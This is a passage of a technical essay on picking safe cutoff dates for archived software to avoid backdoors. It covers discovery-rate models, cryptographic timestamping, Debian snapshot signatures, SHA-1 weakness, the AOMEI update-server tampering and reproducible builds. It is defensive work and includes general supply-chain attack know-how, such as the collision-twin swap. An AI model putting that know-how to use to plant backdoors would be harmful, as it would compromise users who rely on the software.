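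The snapshot can contain only backdoors that entered before its capture. During a short period of *h* years, *t* years ago, about *r* × *h* backdoors entered, and a share *S*(*t*) of them is still hidden. Adding up all such periods from *a* years ago into the indefinite past gives the average number of hidden backdoors in the snapshot:

*B*(*a*) = *r* × ∫ *S*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from *a* to infinity.

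The integral is the area under the curve *S* to the right of *a*. For a copy made today, that area equals the mean hidden period.

Telephone engineers use the same formula to count calls in progress, which also begin at some rate and last for varying times. *The Analysis of Queues with Time-Varying Rates for Telecommunication Models* (Massey, 2002) gives a version for rates that change over time. If backdoors arrive independently, the number hidden follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*B*).

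Let *r* be 0.2, or one backdoor every five years, and let the mean hidden period be two years. The table compares two curves with that mean. Under the exponential curve, *S*(*t*) = exp(−*t*/2), a hidden backdoor has the same chance of discovery every day. Under the long-tailed curve, *S*(*t*) = (1 + *t*/2)⁻², people find many backdoors early and a few very late.

| Age of snapshot | Average number hidden, exponential | Chance of at least one | Average number hidden, long-tailed | Chance of at least one |
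|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.40 | 33% | 0.40 | 33% |
| 2 years | 0.147 | 14% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 5 years | 0.033 | 3% | 0.114 | 11% |
| 10 years | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.067 | 6% |

At ten years, the long-tailed figure is about 25 times the exponential one, although both curves have the same mean.

In this model, an older snapshot is safer only because people have found backdoors in it since its capture. Because *r* is constant, the ten-year-old snapshot had 0.40 hidden backdoors on the day of its capture, the same number as today's copy has now. People have since found most of them, but the operator still has to look up those discoveries and remove the affected code. If nobody has examined the software since its capture, the old snapshot is no safer than a new one.

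Lohn mentions that programmers can unknowingly delete a backdoor while editing. This is a worse problem for archives than for current software, because the current version is then clean, but the old snapshot still has the backdoor and nobody has a reason to look for it. For archived software, *S* should therefore fall only when someone discovers a backdoor.

### Balancing backdoors against old flaws

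Let *c* be the loss from one hidden backdoor, and let known vulnerabilities cost *v* for each year of the snapshot's age. The total expected loss is

*L*(*a*) = *c* × *B*(*a*) + *v* × *a*.

Now move the cutoff back by a short time *h*. This excludes the *r* × *h* backdoors that entered during that time, of which a share *S*(*a*) is still hidden, so it saves *r* × *c* × *S*(*a*) × *h*. It also costs *v* × *h* in extra vulnerabilities. Going further back pays as long as the saving exceeds the cost. *S* falls with age while *v* stays the same, so the total loss is lowest where

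*S*(*a*) = *v* / (*rc*).

Setting the derivative of *L*, which is *v* − *rcS*(*a*), to zero gives the same answer. If *v* is at least *rc*, no age above zero meets this condition, and the operator should take the newest copy.

If the mean hidden period is *μ*, the best age is *μ* × ln(*rc*/*v*) for the exponential curve, where ln is the natural logarithm, and *μ* × (√(*rc*/*v*) − 1) for the long-tailed one. Let *c* be 100, so *rc* is 20. An isolated machine might have *v* = 1 and a networked one *v* = 10, because many published flaws are useful only to an attacker who can reach the machine.

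| Machine | Share still hidden at the best age | Best age, exponential | Expected loss | Best age, long-tailed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 5% | 6.0 years | 8.0 | 6.9 years | 15.9 |
| Networked | 50% | 1.4 years | 33.9 | 0.8 years | 36.6 |

The newest copy has an expected loss of 40 in every case. Isolation makes an older cutoff practical, and choosing one greatly reduces the isolated machine's expected loss. For the networked machine, even the best date reduces the loss only slightly, and a six-year-old copy would raise it to 62 or 70. So an operator who can disconnect a machine should do that first and then choose the date.

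The long-tailed curve falls to 50% sooner than the exponential one but takes longer to reach 5%.

For the isolated machine, the exact age is not critical. Any age from four to ten years gives a loss within about 2.3 of the minimum on either curve. This wide range helps because nobody could estimate the inputs precisely enough to choose between six years and seven.

Older research on security patches addresses a similar problem. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) compared the risk that a new patch is faulty, which falls as other people try it, with the risk of an attack on an unpatched machine, which rises over time. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of 112 patches from 1999 to 2001. Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release.

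They placed the best moment where the falling and rising risks are equal, but the sum of the two risks can be lowest at a different point. In the isolated example with the exponential curve, the risks are equal at 4.4 years and their sum is lowest at 6.0. For the networked machine, the risks are equal at 1.7 years and their sum is lowest at 1.4.

An operator can also lower *v* by backporting fixes for selected flaws. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci studied 350 campaigns by 86 well-resourced attack groups between 2008 and 2020 in *Software Updates Strategies* (2022). They found that a company could install only the updates that fix publicly known flaws, 12% of all updates, without significantly changing its odds of compromise. If backports reduced the networked machine's *v* from 10 to 2, its best age would rise to 4.6 years on the exponential curve and 4.3 on the long-tailed one, though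 the backports would add some risk of their own.

Even the newest copy has known flaws. *Aftershock* (2026) describes working attacks on Android that used 17 flaws already fixed in the main Linux kernel. Where the study could measure the gap between the original fix and the one for Android, the median was 181 days. Flaws that every available copy shares raise the total loss but don't change the best date.

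### When the danger rises on a known date

So far *r* has been constant, which leaves out the main reason for wanting a pre-AI snapshot. Suppose instead that the rate jumped from *r*₀ to a higher *r*₁ at a time *J* years ago. The benefit of going further back then drops suddenly at *J*, because the period before the jump has fewer backdoors to exclude. The best cutoff falls just before the jump whenever

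*r*₀ × *c* × *S*(*J*) < *v* < *r*₁ × *c* × *S*(*J*).

Take the networked machine and the exponential curve, and let the rate have risen from 0.2 to 2 per year three years ago:

| Age of snapshot | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 2 years | 86.8 |
| 2 years 9 months | 48.3 |
| 3 years, just before the jump | 38.9 |
| 3 years 3 months | 40.4 |
| 4 years | 45.4 |

A copy three months too recent adds 9.4 to the loss, while one three months too old adds only about 1.5, so it is better to err on the early side when the date of the jump is a little uncertain.

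If a tenfold jump happened between 1.4 and 6.0 years ago, the best cutoff for this machine is just before the jump. If it was more recent, ordinary backdoors already justify going back 1.4 years. If it was longer ago, the operator should stop at 6.0 years, after the jump, because most of the backdoors from that time are no longer hidden and each further year back adds more risk from old flaws than it removes from backdoors.

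In December 2026, that range runs from the end of 2020 to the summer of 2025. It includes most of the disputed dates for the start of the AI era, so the cutoff depends largely on which date the operator accepts. It also depends on how much the rate jumped. The end of 2024 is the best cutoff if the rate rose by at least about 30% then, but June 2021, when GitHub previewed Copilot, is the best only if the rate rose to more than seven times its earlier level. The assistants of that time are unlikely to have caused such a large rise. A gradual rise would not produce a sharp cutoff.

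The dispute matters much less for the isolated machine. With the exponential curve, ordinary backdoors already move its cutoff back to December 2020, before Copilot was released.

The risk of a backdoor jumps even more sharply at an attacker's first access, because that attacker planted nothing before it. A copy from before that access is therefore free of that attacker's backdoors. *Ancora* (2025), a recovery system for the databases behind web applications, applies this rule. It finds the earliest malicious operation, restores the latest clean backup from before it, and then repeats the legitimate operations that came afterwards. This relies on logs that show when the malicious operations began.

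Other recent work on recovery is less useful for choosing a cutoff date. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) recommends choosing restore points based on both evidence that they are clean and how recent they are. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for AI agents whose stored files an attacker has corrupted, but does not resolve how to estimate when the corruption began.

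### When nobody knows the first day of access

The closest published model comes from research on machine reliability. *Optimal Backward and Backup Policies in Reliability Theory* (Chen, Mizutani and Nakagawa, 2010) considers a machine that is found to have failed at an unknown time. One of its examples is a carmaker deciding how many years of cars to recall. If the carmaker recalls the last three years' cars, it pays for unnecessary parts if only the last two years' cars are defective, and leaves dangerous cars on the road if the last four years' are.

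Let *g* be the cost of each year gone back, *e* the extra cost of each year beyond the true failure date, and *m* the cost of each year missed. The carmaker should go back until the probability of having reached the failure date is

(*m* − *g*) / (*m* + *e*).

For archived software, *g* is the yearly harm from old flaws and *e* can be zero, so the probability becomes 1 − *g*/*m*. If missing a year of the attacker's access does ten times as much harm as using a copy one year older, the operator should go back far enough to be 90% sure that the copy predates the first access.

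The answer also depends on when the failure is likely to have happened. Chen and colleagues give an example with a ten-year history in which *g* is half of *e*. If *m* equals *e* and all dates are equally likely, the best distance is 2.5 years. If early dates are much more likely, it can be 7.1 years. When *m* is five times *e*, the distances for the same two cases are 7.5 and 9.3 years, so the likely date of the failure matters less when a miss does more harm.

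They also consider going back in steps and checking after each one whether the rollback has reached the failure date. In one example, three steps cost 15% less on average than going all the way back at once. An operator tracing a known intruder through good logs could do this. With a latent backdoor, there is no reliable check, so stopping after the first step that looks clean would be a mistake.

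All these calculations assume that an old enough copy exists. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies supercomputers that save their work regularly but may detect an error only much later. With unlimited storage, the detection delay does not affect how often the computer should save. But if it keeps only the last few copies, an error may be older than all of them.

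If an archive deletes copies after one year, a newly discovered backdoor will be older than every remaining copy in 61% of cases on the exponential curve and 44% on the long-tailed one. Keeping copies for seven years lowers these figures to 3% and 5%.

### Which inputs change the answer most

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the best age in years.

| Change | Isolated, exponential | Isolated, long-tailed | Networked, exponential | Networked, long-tailed |
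|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean hidden period of 1 year | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Mean hidden period of 5 years | 15.0 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| *rc* ten times lower | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| *rc* ten times higher | 10.6 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The best age is proportional to the mean hidden period. The rate and the loss affect it only through their product, *rc*, so an operator who is unsure of both only needs to estimate that product. A tenfold error in *rc* shifts the best age by at most 4.6 years on the exponential curve, but can shift it by almost 20 years on the long-tailed curve.

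The number of discoveries is almost useless for estimating the mean hidden period. If people eventually find every backdoor and conditions stay constant, they will find 0.2 per year whether backdoors stay hidden for two years on average or twenty. But today's copy would contain 0.4 hidden backdoors on average in the first case and four in the second.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with undiagnosed infections. Crump and Medley (2015), in *Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework*, point out that you cannot work out both the infection rate and the delay before diagnosis from the number of diagnoses alone. They estimated the delay separately from 49 patients, mostly military personnel who had spent short, known periods in countries with leprosy. Their model also allows the effort put into diagnosis to change over time. Estimates for software need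 a similar adjustment, because AI tools may now find old backdoors faster than people did.

*A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected* (Fellows, Morris and colleagues, 2015) uses the dates of patients' last negative tests to limit when each infection could have happened. It estimates that 347 men who have sex with men in the Seattle area had undiagnosed HIV, or 687 if every infection happened right after the last negative test. Even with good data, the two estimates differ by a factor of two. The method also assumes that nobody stays undiagnosed for more than 18 years, because nearly everyone with untreated HIV has developed AIDS by then. There is no similar time limit for an unused backdoor, because it never produces symptoms.

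If more than 5% of backdoors stay hidden forever, *S* never falls to the isolated machine's 5% threshold, and the model has no best age. The operator would then take the oldest copy that still does the job. A permanently hidden share that large is plausible, because Lohn estimates that 68% of the lines in Firefox's JavaScript code will never change, a far larger share than in its main program code.

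A mixture of fast and slow discoveries gives even more extreme results. Fast discoveries matter when programmers decide how soon to install a new release. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten software package attacks William Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that Dependabot, its automatic updating program, now waits three days before proposing a new release unless it is a security fix. Many projects wait longer, and *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that seven days was the most common setting. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors.

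Suppose 80% of backdoors stay hidden for four days on average and the rest for about ten years, so the overall mean is still two years. The best age is then about four days for the networked machine and 13.8 years for the isolated one. Someone who restores only once gains almost nothing from the four-day wait, because a short-lived backdoor is rarely present on any given day, but someone who updates daily without waiting could install every one of them.

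The best age also depends on the assumption that old flaws do the same amount of harm every year. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimate that programmers fix the flaws in a snapshot quickly at first and then more slowly. If the yearly harm starts at *v* and declines at that pace, the best ages on the exponential curve roughly double, to 11.7 years for the isolated machine and 2.7 for the networked one.

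### Attackers who adapt, overlapping losses and many components

The model assumes attackers ignore the operator's plans, but if an operator announces a rule such as "always restore software that is three years old", attackers can plant a backdoor and leave it unused for three years. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* warns that patient attackers may similarly delay running their code to outlast a waiting period of a few days. A fixed date in the past is safer because nobody can add a backdoor to a copy that is already sealed.

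Attackers can still study a sealed copy for accidental flaws. If the announcement doubled the networked machine's *v* to 20, *v* would equal *rc* and the newest copy would be best.

Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice to delay installing fixes would become much less effective if everybody followed it, since somebody has to run into the faulty ones first. Similarly, an old snapshot gets safer only while other people keep using and examining the software.

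Losses may not add up as the formula assumes, because one backdoor can be enough to take over a machine and a second may do little extra harm. If the total loss is *c* whether a copy contains one backdoor or several, the networked machine's best age falls from 1.4 to 0.9 years on the exponential curve and from 0.8 to 0.4 years on the long-tailed one. The isolated machine's best age hardly changes on the exponential curve, because a six-year-old copy rarely contains even one backdoor.

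When losses overlap and there has been a jump, going back a short way can be nearly useless even if going back further would work. In the earlier example, today's copy contains 3.2 hidden backdoors on average. Going back six months reduces the expected loss only from 96 to 95, because the machine almost certainly still has at least one backdoor. Going back three years, to just before the jump, reduces it to 39.

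The loss *c* can also grow with the number of users. If a whole country restores its hospitals and power stations from the same snapshot, a single backdoor could affect all of them at once.

Finally, a single date for a whole system doesn't reflect the large differences between its parts. Reviewers can examine malicious code in a source repository more easily than tampering on a build machine, as Ohm and colleagues note, so *S* depends on how the backdoor got in. The harm from old flaws also differs as much between a web server and a program that never uses the network.

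Suppose the networked machine has two parts with equal backdoor risk, but the more exposed part accounts for 9 of the 10 units of yearly vulnerability cost. With the exponential curve and a single date, the lowest expected loss is 33.9. With separate dates, the best ages are about 11 weeks for the exposed part and 4.6 years for the other, which lowers the expected loss to 26.5 if the two parts still work together.

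## Proving when a copy was made and that it has not changed

A cutoff date only helps if the operator can tell which snapshots meet it. An operator who chose the end of 2020 and finds a disk labelled "November 2020" needs evidence that the label is true and that nobody has changed the files since. Good evidence of both exists for some archives, but it cannot show that the software is harmless, since a correctly dated, unaltered copy of xz-utils 5.6.0 still contains Jia Tan's backdoor.

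### Dates that prove little

A file's timestamp is as easy to fake as a date in Git, because anyone who controls the machine can change it. Dates can also be wrong by accident. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* compares a 2025 Debian package of xz-utils with its repository and finds the same changelog entry dated 18:32:16 in one and 18:36:59 in the other, probably because a maintainer made a mistake.

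A signature is harder to fake, but the date inside it comes from the signer's own clock. A thief who steals a project's 2015 signing key in 2026 can set a computer's clock back and sign a backdoored file so that the signature looks eleven years old. Expiry dates on keys don't prevent this, because anyone checking old software has to accept expired keys.

### Timestamps

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to date a file without relying on anyone's honesty. An inventor can date ideas in a bound notebook because late insertions leave marks on the paper. Since a digital file can be changed without leaving any marks on the disk, Haber and Stornetta tied the date to the file's hash.

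In the simplest version, the owner sends a file's hash to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. It never sees the file and doesn't need to keep records. Timestamp authorities that follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, work much the same way. The operator has to trust the authority's clock and key, because a dishonest authority, or a thief with its key, can sign any date. Using several unrelated authorities makes forgery harder.

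Haber and Stornetta reduced the need for trust by linking the timestamps. The service numbers its certificates, and each one contains the time, the client's identity and the hash that the client submitted. Certificate *n* also contains a link to the one before it:

*L*ₙ = (*t*ₙ₋₁, *id*ₙ₋₁, *y*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*L*ₙ₋₁)).

Here *t* is the time, *id* the client, *y* the submitted hash and *H* a hash function. Once the next request arrives, the service tells client *n* which client sent it.

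Suppose a client bribes the service in 2026 to issue a certificate dated 2020. The certificates that the service issued just after that date in 2020 would have to contain the new client's hash, but other clients already hold those certificates. Anyone who doubts the new certificate can ask the next client for theirs, then the client after that, and so on. To cheat, the service would need a chain of fake clients long enough that the questioner gives up before reaching the end. The method relies on some clients keeping their certificates, which is hard to ensure over decades.

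In a second scheme, the file's hash selects *k* other users at random, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. If a share *ε* of the users is dishonest, a forger must try about *ε*⁻ᵏ different hashes before one selects only accomplices. With 10% dishonest users and 20 witnesses, that is about 10²⁰ attempts.

All these methods prove that a file existed by a certain date. The file may be much older, but that does not matter to an operator who only has to rule out a later origin.

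### From a file to a newspaper

A hash printed in a newspaper is good evidence that the software copy existed by that date, because libraries in many places keep the newspaper. Printing every hash would be far too expensive, so *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many hashes into one with a hash tree.

Suppose eight people submit hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈ to a service on 14 November 2020, and *h*₃ is the hash of an archive's snapshot. Let *H*(*x*, *y*) be the hash of *x* followed by *y*.

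1. The service combines neighbouring pairs: *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), and likewise *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
2. It combines the results into *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₆₇₈ = *H*(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈).
3. It computes the root, *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈), and prints it in the next day's newspaper.
4. It sends the archive three hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and notes whether each belongs on the left or the right.

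In 2050, a verifier computes *h*₃ from the snapshot, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₂₃₄, and combines that with *h*₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If the result matches the root printed in the newspaper, the snapshot existed by 15 November 2020 and has not changed since. Doubling the number of submissions adds one hash to each proof, so a proof for a tree with a million files needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

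The verifier therefore needs the exact file, the three hashes in the right order, a description of the hash function and a trustworthy copy of the newspaper. The service no longer has to exist. After an attack on computers everywhere, the verifier should check the newspaper on paper or microfilm, since the attacker could have altered an online scan, and should compute the hashes on a machine that the attacker could not have reached.

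Surety, a company that sells such timestamps, publishes its summary hashes in The New York Times. In NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, Haber explains that every bit of the printed hash depends on every request Surety has received since 1995. Smaller services can submit their root hashes to a bigger one. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a service that builds a new tree every second and submits the results to a more widely trusted service, so that a verifier no longer needs the original service.

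OpenTimestamps, a free project, uses Bitcoin in place of the newspaper. It combines many users' hashes into a tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Thousands of computers hold copies of Bitcoin's ledger, and changing an old entry would mean redoing an enormous amount of computation. The recorded time can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a cutoff. *Why I Timestamped My Journal* (2024) describes using Bitcoin to show that a journal existed before AI could have written it. It says a historical copy of the ledger should be enough even if people abandon Bitcoin, but the verifier would then need a good reason to trust that copy.

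Nobody can timestamp a file retroactively. If an archive did not record the hash of its 2020 snapshot anywhere outside its own control, a timestamp made today proves only that the snapshot existed in December 2026.

### Debian's signed indexes

Some old software has useful evidence even though nobody set out to timestamp it. For example, snapshot.debian.org keeps past states of Debian's package collection going back to 2005. Debian says the states from October 2009, for instance, were about six hours apart. Each state includes the index that Debian signed at the time.

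According to the manual for APT, Debian's program for installing software, a maintainer signs a package and uploads it. Debian checks and removes the signature, then records the package's hash in an index file called Packages. It records the hashes of the Packages files in a Release file, which it signs with its own key. This is another hash tree, so timestamping one small Release file also timestamps the contents of tens of thousands of packages.

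To check an old index, the user often has to turn off the expiry check, because many Release files expire after a short time so that an attacker cannot pass off old software as current. The signing key may also have expired, and Wise (2020) noted on a Debian mailing list that APT cannot treat an expired key as valid. Marking the whole source as trusted gets around this but disables the signature check completely. Running APT with its clock set to the past keeps the check. A reply in the same discussion outlined a service that would check the original signature and then sign the index again, but its users would also have to trust the new key and the machine that holds it.

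Debian publishes its retired signing keys back to 2002 but warns against relying on that web page alone. An old installation disc is a better source for an old key. Bayer and colleagues point out that if someone timestamps a file together with its signature before the signing key is stolen, the signature remains good evidence afterward.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) applies this idea to Debian. It proposes submitting every Release file to a public, append-only log built as a hash tree. Users keep the latest root they have seen and check that each new tree contains everything in the old one. With such a log, an operator could check an old package using the keys that were valid at the time.

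The Debian archive has gaps. Imports failed between 4 and 8 September 2019 because one package had an extremely long file name, and those snapshots are lost. A user who asks for a missing time gets the latest earlier state, which is safe for a cutoff because it contains nothing added after the requested time.

### When a hash function weakens

Git identifies every file and every recorded change by its hash, and each change includes the hash of the one before. A single trusted hash therefore fixes the contents of a repository and its whole history. But Corbet (2025) points out in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more* that the repository is only as secure as the hash function. Git still uses SHA-1 by default, and on 23 February 2017 researchers published a SHA-1 collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash.

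The researchers had to create the two files together. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a file that matches an existing file's SHA-1 hash, so an attacker still cannot replace an honest programmer's file from 2015. But an attacker who supplies the original file could prepare a harmless version and a malicious twin, get the harmless one accepted, and later swap in the twin without changing any hash or signature. Compressed test files like those in xz-utils would suit this attack well.

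This attack does not falsify the date, because the attacker has to create the malicious file before the harmless file with the same hash enters the archive. An AI system built in 2026 could not use it to add new code to a repository whose hash someone published in 2020. However, the file in the archive may not be the one that reviewers read. If someone learned to create a new file that matches an existing SHA-1 hash, the published hash would no longer prove the date either.

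Since release 2.13, Git has used a version of SHA-1 that resists the 2017 attack, but Git's documentation still calls SHA-1 weak. The project chose SHA-256 as the replacement in 2018 and plans to make it the default in Git 3.0. Git 3.0 was still not out on 2 December 2026, when Nesbitt (2026) covered a preview of an earlier version in *This Week in Source Control*. GitHub did not support SHA-256 repositories in September, according to DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the horizon*. Chacon (2026) argues in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that the change will be enormously expensive and achieve nothing. In any case, the change will not help old archives much, because Git's plan excludes strengthening existing signatures that rely on SHA-1.

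An archive can protect itself by renewing its timestamps before their hash function is broken. Suppose it has a SHA-1 timestamp from 2015. In 2026 it hashes the complete file and the old certificate together with SHA-256 and timestamps the result. If someone breaks SHA-1 completely in 2030, the archive can still show that it held this file in 2026, when nobody could yet have made a new file to fit the 2015 certificate. If it waits until 2031 to renew, a forger could already have made such a file.

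The renewal has to include the file. Haber and Stornetta originally suggested renewing only the certificate, but a forger who can match the old hash could then attach the renewed certificate to a different file. Bayer and colleagues corrected this mistake. *MoPS* (2017), a proposal for long-term storage, likewise requires rehashing all the data before the old hash function fails. Rehashing snapshot.debian.org would be a big job, since it held 172 terabytes in October 2024. Surety uses two hash functions, SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160, so that a weakness in one does not immediately ruin the evidence.

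### Independent archives, discs and film

Software Heritage, the non-profit source code archive, gives each item an identifier computed from its contents. A file's identifier is "swh:1:cnt:" followed by a hash, and folders, recorded changes, releases and complete repository states have similar identifiers. If a 2019 article printed an identifier, a reader can take a copy of the code from anywhere, recompute the identifier and see whether it matches. In the comments under Undark's *A Wayback Machine for Source Code*, a member of the project explains that the whole archive is a hash tree like Git's.

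Software Heritage's identifiers do not contain the capture date, which it records separately. An operator therefore has to trust its records or find a dated publication that quotes the identifier. The current identifiers also use Git's SHA-1 hashes, so anyone relying on them should compute a SHA-256 hash of the code as well.

Factory-pressed discs provide a different kind of evidence, because nobody can rewrite them and thousands of identical copies may be sitting in libraries and cupboards. An operator can buy three from unrelated sellers and compare their hashes. This is particularly useful where signatures are missing. For example, Debian does not sign the Release files on its CDs, according to the Debian Wiki's *All about secure apt*.

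Recordable discs, write-once tapes and film also prevent later changes, but a forger can write new data onto an old blank disc and label it 2019. Film in a well-documented store such as the Arctic Code Vault is more convincing because outsiders recorded its arrival. Online storage that blocks overwriting relies on software that an intruder might control. For all of these, a hash published when the data was written would settle most doubts about the date.

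Copies in several places help most when nobody controls them all. Three organisations provide hosting for snapshot.debian.org, but in 2024 a single new server was importing all the updates. This arrangement protects against a fire or a broken disk, but a bad file saved by the importing server would reach every site. Better evidence, such as Gentoo's old hash of xz-utils 5.4.2, comes from organisations that downloaded the software separately and have different administrators.

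### When the archive captures the wrong file

A perfect timestamp cannot help if the archive downloaded a malicious file to begin with. In October 2026, security companies disclosed an attack on AOMEI, which makes a Windows backup program called Backupper. The attackers had tampered with its update servers repeatedly between April and July. Mandiant's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that each change lasted only five to ten minutes before the attackers restored the original files, and that its investigators had never seen such short windows in an attack of this kind. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) gives the three confirmed windows:

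| Date in 2026 | Time (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 05:40 to 05:50 | 10 minutes |
| 16 July | 08:33 to 08:39 | 6 minutes |
| 20 July | 10:35 to 10:40 | 5 minutes |

An archive that saved the update files on 28 May would have got genuine files at 05:35, a backdoor at 05:45, and genuine files again at 05:55. All three copies could carry valid timestamps for that day.

Backupper's hash check gave no protection. According to *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026), the program downloaded a settings file that named both the package to fetch and its expected hash. Nothing authenticated the settings file, so the attackers put in the hash of their own package. A search for the malicious program's hash in VirusTotal, a large public database of suspicious files, found nothing.

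An archive that saves files every six hours, at times unrelated to the attacks, has about a 6% chance of saving files during at least one of the three windows. It will usually have only genuine files and no trace of the attacks. If it does save a malicious file, the hash will differ from those in the captures before and after, so somebody can notice the change.

Archives should therefore record the hash of every download and compare hashes from several download points and at different times. The attackers changed AOMEI's own servers, so people in Paris and Tokyo who downloaded the files in the same minute could have received the same backdoor and taken the matching hashes as proof that the files were safe. A second download the next day would have given a different hash. Ordinary updates also change the hash, so the archive should set the file aside until someone has explained the difference.

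It also helps to record the exact time of each download. AOMEI investigated after a first warning in June but could not find the cause. According to Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, it found traces of the intruders only after researchers told it exactly when the tampering had happened. An archive with exact times can check its copies against the published windows of tampering, whereas one that recorded only the day would have to discard everything from the three dates on which those windows fell. Google's researchers think there were probably more windows that they did not see, so a cautious operator would reject every copy from April onwards unless its hash matches one recorded before the attack.

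## Rebuilding archived programs to check the machines that compiled them

A timestamp can show that nobody has changed an archived program since 2020, but not whether the machine that compiled it had already added a backdoor. To check, somebody can compile the same source code on a different machine and compare the hashes of the new and archived files. The hashes will differ if the original machine inserted something and the second machine did not.

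The comparison is useful only if two uncompromised machines produce identical files, and most software needs some work before this happens. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the chosen files bit for bit. The build environment consists of the compiler, the other software on the machine, and the machine's settings.

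### Why two honest builds differ

A program that displays "compiled on 5 September 2022" will display a different date if someone recompiles it in 2026, so the two files will have different hashes. Dates and times are the biggest source of such mismatches, according to *Timestamps*, a guide from the Reproducible Builds project. Programmers include some of them on purpose, but many build tools record the current time by default, and most archive formats store the time when each file last changed.

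The usual remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it use that date instead of the current time. Debian sets it to the date of the latest entry in the package's changelog, so the date stays the same whenever someone recompiles the package. Turning back the computer's clock is less reliable. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* points out that long builds take varying amounts of time, so a tool that runs near the end would still record a different time.

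Some tools ignore the setting, but a program called strip-nondeterminism can remove or standardise the dates in their output afterwards. Another program, libfaketime, returns a fixed date whenever a tool requests the time, but it can break builds that measure how long something takes. In Tor Browser builds, it caused new differences when several compilation jobs ran at once.

Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* describes 16 kinds of variation, including these:

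| What varies | How it affects the compiled file | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Folder path | The compiler records where the source code was | Record a relative path, or compile in the same folder |
| File order | Different machines list the same files in a different order, and the build combines them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Parallel jobs | Several jobs run at once and finish in a different order each time | Sort their results |
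| Language settings | Tools write text differently depending on the user's language | Use the same setting everywhere |
| User or computer name | The build copies the name into its output | Leave the name out |
| Unused memory | The build saves leftover data along with the real data | Clear the memory first |

All of these are harmless, but they make the comparison useless. If a program's hash changes with every build, a changed hash is no reason to suspect a backdoor.

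### Rebuilding one Debian package

Anyone who recompiles a program years later needs the compiler and libraries from the original build, because newer versions often produce different code. Debian's build machines therefore save a build record for each package, a text file whose name ends in ".buildinfo". It lists the exact version of every package installed on the machine during the build and the hashes of the resulting files. Debian's developers designed these records in 2014, so packages compiled before then have none.

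Suppose an operator has an archived copy of hello 2.10-2, a tiny program that prints a greeting. The manual for *debrebuild*, a Debian tool that automates most of the rebuilding, uses this package as its example.

1. The operator finds the build record, hello_2.10-2_amd64.buildinfo, and checks its signature. This has to happen first, because debrebuild ignores signatures.
2. An online service called metasnap looks up when Debian's collection contained each listed version. Schauer Marin Rodrigues and Pierret (2021), in *Making use of snapshot.debian.org for fun and profit*, explain that the snapshot archive itself records only when a file first appeared.
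3. A second tool, which Debian's *debootsnap* documents, downloads exactly those versions from snapshot.debian.org and assembles them into a small, separate Debian system.
4. Inside that system, debrebuild compiles the source code of hello. It can use the same folder path as the original build.
5. The tool compares the hash of each new file with the hash in the build record.
6. The operator compares the new hash with that of the archived copy as well. Someone may have swapped the archived file after the build machine wrote the record, and step 5 would not reveal that.

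If the hashes differ, the operator can run diffoscope, a program that unpacks both files, and any files packed inside them, and lists the differences. People still have to work out what caused them. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that in May a package called condor gave inconsistent results. Vagrant Cascadian, a Debian developer, followed a hunch and found that the build was copying the version number of the machine's Linux kernel into the program. An operator with an old copy of condor could test that explanation by compiling the package under the original kernel version and checking whether the difference disappears.

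Old packages have been hard to obtain. In 2021, the developers of Qubes OS, an operating system designed for security, found that Debian's archive of old packages, snapshot.debian.org, kept cutting off their connections and could not handle the load of rebuilding even one package. According to Qubes OS's *Reproducible builds for Debian*, a developer spent three to four months copying 4.2 terabytes of the archive to a server at home. The project used that copy to rebuild more than 80% of the packages in Debian's development version.

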